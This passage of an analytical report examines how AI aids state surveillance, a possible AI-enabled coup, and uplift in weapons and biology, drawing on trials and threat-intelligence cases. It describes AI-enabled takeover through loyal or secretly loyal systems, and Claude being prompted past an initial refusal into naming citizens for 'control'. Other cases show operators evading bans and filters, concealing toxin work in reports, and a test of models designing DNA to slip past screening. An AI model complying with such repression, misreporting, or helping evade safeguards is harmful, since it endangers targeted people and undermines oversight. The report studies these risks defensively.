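| Operation | Access to information | People who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Malian interception system | Connections to all three mobile networks; the national biometric register | Security services that detain people |
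| Religious-affairs office | Mostly public sources | Officials who put pressure on religious leaders |
| Recruitment in Syria | Chat groups that the operator had already copied | An intelligence officer to handle recruits; police in Xinjiang to pressure relatives |
| Chinese city police and security offices | A government surveillance database | Officers who summon, follow or intercept people |
| Iranian surveillance units | National ID numbers and criminal records | Officials who use the "action" tab in each person's file |

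As the middle column shows, a private criminal with the same model could not build the Malian system, because it depends on access to a mobile operator's network, which the Malian state was in a position to get. In a country where companies can go to court and judges can refuse, that access is a real constraint, and AI does nothing to ease it. Public social media posts are the exception, since anyone can collect them.

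The limit seems to have moved to the last column. Suppose the religious-affairs office writes 2,000 reports a month and a superior spends 15 minutes reading each. Three full-time readers could keep up. But if each report led to a half-day visit by two officers, the state would need about 100 officers. A government can produce reports on people far faster than it can question them, though some of the people it watches will censor themselves even without a visit.

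AI companies can sometimes refuse to take part, much as a human employee might. Claude declined to carry out covert interrogation in the Syrian operation. It also refused a Chinese police academy student's request for a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named 10 private citizens for "control", the authorities' term for interception, coercive questioning and close monitoring. When Claude refused to profile people for Iranian units, they had it build much of the surveillance software instead. A model that sees only one harmless-looking piece of a project has less reason to refuse than an engineer who knows what the system is for. The agency in Mali can run its own model without any company's permission.

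### Whether a ruler could do without other people

The need for willing collaborators may be the most important remaining constraint on repression. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove it. They point out that even dictators have always depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders, leak plans or change sides. If AI systems could do these people's jobs and were loyal to one person, a small group could seize or keep power without much help.

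The paper describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys only the leader. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that others then use. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade on a scale no one else can match. The proposed remedies include training AI to refuse to help with a coup, independent checks for hidden loyalties and shared access to powerful systems.

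On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, and the security forces were ready to act but did not attack them. Although the government had more information about its citizens than almost any other in history, that evening it lacked people willing to use force. Better surveillance would not have helped it, but armed machines that obeyed orders might have.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) came out at about the same time and can be read as a reply, though it was not written as one. They distinguish what a model can do from what organisations hand over to it. Where mistakes are costly, they expect institutions to test and adopt AI slowly, over decades. They also argue that power comes from control of things such as money, institutions and physical force, which intelligence alone does not supply. On this view, a ruler who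 wanted to replace the police would first have to persuade the police, the army and the ministries to install their own replacements, and those people could foresee the result.

The cases here support each side on a different point. Security offices have adopted AI for desk work far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests. One Chinese state security bureau has already used Claude to write its staff a manual on using AI for surveillance. A ruler facing a revolt may also tolerate errors that would stop a hospital or an airline from using a system, as Mali's service tolerated one with no check for court orders. But none of these operations replaced the people who make arrests, and a person still chose the targets in every one.

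Most of the disagreement is therefore about physical force. If police and soldiers remain human, AI surveillance makes repression cheaper and more precise, but a ruler still needs thousands of people to cooperate. If machines replace them, that constraint would depend on whether the machines can refuse orders and on who trains them.

Smaller staffs already leave fewer people who might warn a target or take documents to a journalist. Anthropic could notice the religious-affairs office only because the office used an American company's model.

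## Weapons and biology: harms that need physical work

A hacker or a surveillance analyst can do the whole job at a keyboard, while someone who wants to build a weapon also has to obtain materials, work with equipment, test the result and diagnose failures. A language model can help plan all of this, but how much harm it adds depends on how hard the physical steps are.

### Know-how and the history of weapons programmes

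Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the best-known case that tacit knowledge limits biological weapons. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that intangible factors, such as how scientists share skills and learn from one another, held back even state programmes. Security scholars who reviewed her later book in an ISSF roundtable singled out her interviews with people who had worked in the Russian and American programmes.

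Secrecy makes the problem worse because it restricts who can learn from whom. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Scientists who don't know what a project is for find it harder to notice that a colleague has already solved their problem.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds the same constraints in smaller programmes, including South Africa's and that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group. Aum had money and university-trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s are not known to have hurt anyone. In 1995 it killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon. A few failed programmes can't show how much of the failure came from missing know-how and how much from bad management. Aum was also active before online videos and cheap made-to-order DNA were available.

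In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. The three work with SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. They estimate that a person can learn basic hand techniques without a supervisor in weeks, and can learn to run a procedure and spot common failures in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, so basic laboratory skill is common.

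Their argument depends on the premise that the simplest route to biological harm needs only basic skills. They don't demonstrate this, and doing so publicly would be dangerous. If the premise is right, inexperience delays an attacker by months. The delay is much longer if the attacker also has to diagnose unfamiliar failures, and Aum's scientists had more than basic skills.

Technology has also made some know-how easier to get. Revill and Jefferson (2023) conclude that information and communications technology has partly eroded tacit knowledge. Some companies sell kits that simplify routine steps, and others do laboratory work to order, so a customer can buy a step instead of learning it. But a supplier can ask what the work is for, so buying a step carries a risk of detection. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools, including AI,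 require new expertise to solve the problems they create.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of whether AI can supply these skills in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time, with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

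The participants' five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks.

| Result | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
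| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. But the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

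The trial was designed for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people finished. As a result, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it was too small to show that they were useless.

The study is also strong evidence that the physical work was hard. About 94% of participants did not complete the sequence, even though the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real group would have to find. However, more than half of the internet group grew cells, a task that experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things.

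A later analysis of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that hand skill wasn't the only obstacle. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which can be done entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 31 used the wrong pieces or the wrong method in their last attempt. The models had often given wrong advice. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded.

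If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The true number would probably be lower, since people who noticed bad advice may also have been more careful in the physical work. Both bad advice and lack of skill limited the participants, since most people with a correct plan still failed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

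### Trials that stop at a written plan

Most other trials judge answers or plans, and AI does much better in those. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. They beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. AI models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not using them as effectively as they could. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that the contrast with the laboratory trial suggests AI helps much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

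AI companies also run such trials before they release a model. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only one among seven companies, an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more careful trial by Amazon staff and outside consultants that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One group of non-experts planned with AI, another planned without it, and a third planned without AI and then revised the plan with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. Some AI-assisted plans earned ratings equivalent to an expert's instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, and someone with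 a good plan would still need to obtain the radioactive material.

Anthropic tested people with more training in a trial it reported in April 2026. Biologists with doctorates, but no weapons experience, had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult virology task. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Plans written with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, averaged 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 with the earlier Opus 4.6. Even the best plan had two, so by the graders' standard every plan would have failed as written. Having fewer errors mainly helps someone who can find and fix the rest, and Anthropic adds that even experts would find a perfect plan difficult to carry out.

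Stronger models have reduced the advantage of specialists, at least in design work done on paper. In a harmless exercise that Anthropic reported in June 2026, pairs of one biologist and one AI specialist designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist outscored all three teams that had one. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with a newer model for a September report, the teams with a plant-disease specialist scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. All the biologists had doctorates, so the exercises provide little evidence about novices.

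In another part of the June tests, five teams of three planned a biological attack. They reported that the model helped them least with acquiring and producing the agent, the steps closest to physical work. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The September tests also found that users who knew enough to challenge the model caught its errors more often than others did, so such a model helps trained people more reliably than novices.

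*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of the September tests, agrees that the model probably can't replace top experts in chemical or biological weapons. But it points out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests, with only three rating chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check.

In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection published a small trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report*. The trial tested whether Reflection's new model, Beam, helped novices more than a rival model did, so it doesn't measure how much either model adds to an ordinary internet search. The result was not statistically significant, and the participants never entered a laboratory.

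| Trial | Participants | Models | What researchers judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | Cells, DNA and virus made in a laboratory |
| Zhang | Novices | Early 2026 at the latest | Answers to computer-based problems |
| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts with some science | Mid-2026 at the latest | Written attack plans |
| Anthropic, virology | Biologists with doctorates | Up to April 2026 | Written procedure |
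| Anthropic, crop disease | Biologists paired with AI specialists | June 2026 | Written research strategy |
| Reflection | Novices | Late 2026 | Written plan |

The only large laboratory trial used models that are now about 18 months old, and the trials with newer models tested only written tasks. These trials don't establish whether current models help novices do laboratory work.

### A rocket, a drone swarm and a buyer

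Anthropic's September 2026 report describes six groups or individuals who used Claude for work on conventional weapons, which the report defines as guns, missiles, drones and the systems that control them. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects. It used Claude in place of software engineers to write the programs that steer and stabilise a flying vehicle. The group ran several copies of the model at once and gave them different jobs, such as research, writing code and reviewing it. Anthropic blocked many of the requests but not all.

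The group then fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, members returned to ask Claude why. AI had done much of the work of a software team, but the failure appeared only when the group launched real hardware. Anthropic has no evidence that the group has produced a working weapon. Banning the accounts didn't remove the simulation tools the group had already built, which run without Claude.

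The second group was probably a small team of Russian freelancers. They used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones designed to choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report any flights. The team claimed to have funding from Russian state bodies, which Anthropic could not confirm. Eight of the nine accounts linked to the team did only ordinary freelance work, which suggests that its members were already competent programmers.

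Two of the Chinese cases also involved design work. One user had Claude draft a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to stop torpedoes, then criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer. A defence manufacturer still had to approve the work before it could move on to testing. Another user built 12 versions of a program for planning attacks on air defences, and partway through changed its default scenario to targets in Taiwan. A third user collected public information about foreign weapons and their suppliers.

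The other Russian case was about getting parts. Someone who claimed to manage procurement at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong that could supply European-made goods. Claude also drafted the enquiries in three languages and the tender documents. Software agents collected prices for about 40 items per tender. In briefings to a superior, the buyer openly described the aim as avoiding European trade controls.

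This case suggests that AI can help with obtaining materials. Export controls work partly by making a forbidden purchase laborious, and a model can take over much of the searching and paperwork. But someone still has to agree to sell and ship the goods. Anthropic describes one order as already shipped but doesn't establish how many of the restricted goods arrived, so the model's effect on supply is unknown. Anthropic also found such work hard to stop, because each request looked like ordinary business.

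### Scientists who already had laboratories

The five biology cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not accuse any of them of intending harm. It withheld the names of institutions and countries. Much of the research could lead to medicines or vaccines as well as weapons.

In the first case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in regions that Anthropic doesn't serve. One user asked for help with a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's filter blocked the request. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days and later sent another company's model the prompts that Claude would refuse.

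The second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this person to two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical, such as analysing data and designing studies. The research group probably had physical samples of the virus, which a model could not have provided.

In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a whole grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The application described access to high-containment laboratories. The remaining two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, partly with medical aims. One asked Claude to keep the proteins' identity vague in progress reports to a national research programme.

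Anthropic's filters let most of the toxin work through because they are designed to stop novices from making known weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no legal safeguards exist against such use. Anthropic concluded that the cases don't show an imminent threat. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

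| Case | What AI supplied | What the people already had | What AI did not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemeni group | Software engineering and review | Rockets and a place to launch them | A successful test |
| Russian drone team | Swarm software | Programming skill, circuit boards | Working aircraft |
| Moscow buyer | Supplier searches and paperwork | A job in procurement, customers | Sellers willing to ship |
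| Biology researchers | Grant applications, analysis and reports | Scientific training and, in at least some cases, laboratories | Experiments and live material |

In most of these cases, AI did the work of engineers, analysts or clerks, while hardware, facilities and tests had to come from elsewhere. This pattern fits the narrowest-step rule. However, Anthropic chose notable cases, which would not include a novice who got a bad answer and gave up before reaching a laboratory. The cases therefore show who can already put AI to use, but are weak evidence about how many others try.

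### Robots and better advice

Robots could replace some of the hand skill that the novices lacked. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA successfully. Hong and colleagues' participants also had access to o4-mini, among other models, and most of them failed at DNA assembly. The comparison favors the robot, because the benchmark's designers chose the task and had the robot ready. But it suggests that some of the novices' difficulty came from having to question the model and carry out its advice.

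AI may also help people work out why an experiment failed, which Jia and colleagues count among the slowest skills to learn. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a set of virology questions that include images, compared with 22% for experts. However, Hong and colleagues chose models that scored high on such tests, and the novices in their study gained little. Evidence from real experiments is more relevant, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology* reports that GPT-5 improved a laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. Those experiments were tightly controlled and involved professionals, so they show that a model can learn from failed experiments but not that a novice could run them.

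*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes systems that combine AI with smart glasses and robots to guide people through lab work. Such guidance would address the weakness of text, which participants in the study by Hong and colleagues made up for with videos. The paper also says that none of the research it reviews demonstrates a complete path to a weapon.

Automated laboratories that customers can use remotely would spread these abilities further. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that they may make specialised skills less of a barrier, though people are still essential for overseeing and carrying out the work. For a small group without a laboratory, the limit would then be access to one. A company that runs a remote laboratory can check its customers and refuse orders. A state with its own robots would avoid these checks, but it needs the help less because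 it can already hire scientists.

Suppliers of made-to-order DNA can be another checkpoint if they screen orders. Anthropic has tested whether its models could design DNA that gets past such screening and still works. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, but Anthropic doubts that the test predicts success in a laboratory and plans to drop it.

The companies no longer treat the physical barrier as sufficient protection. Anthropic says tests of its 2025 models clearly showed they could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but it can't say the same of its current models. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats the GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk, and it has added safeguards. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and Anthropic is supporting longer studies of tacit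 knowledge and laboratory skill.

Better AI models could help rocket and drone engineers learn more from each field test. The Yemeni group began analysing its failed launch within hours, which might otherwise have had to wait for a specialist. If engineers learn more from each failure, they need fewer launches and less hardware to reach a working design. Nobody has measured how many launches this would save, and the group would still have to build and fire the next rocket to find out whether the advice was right.
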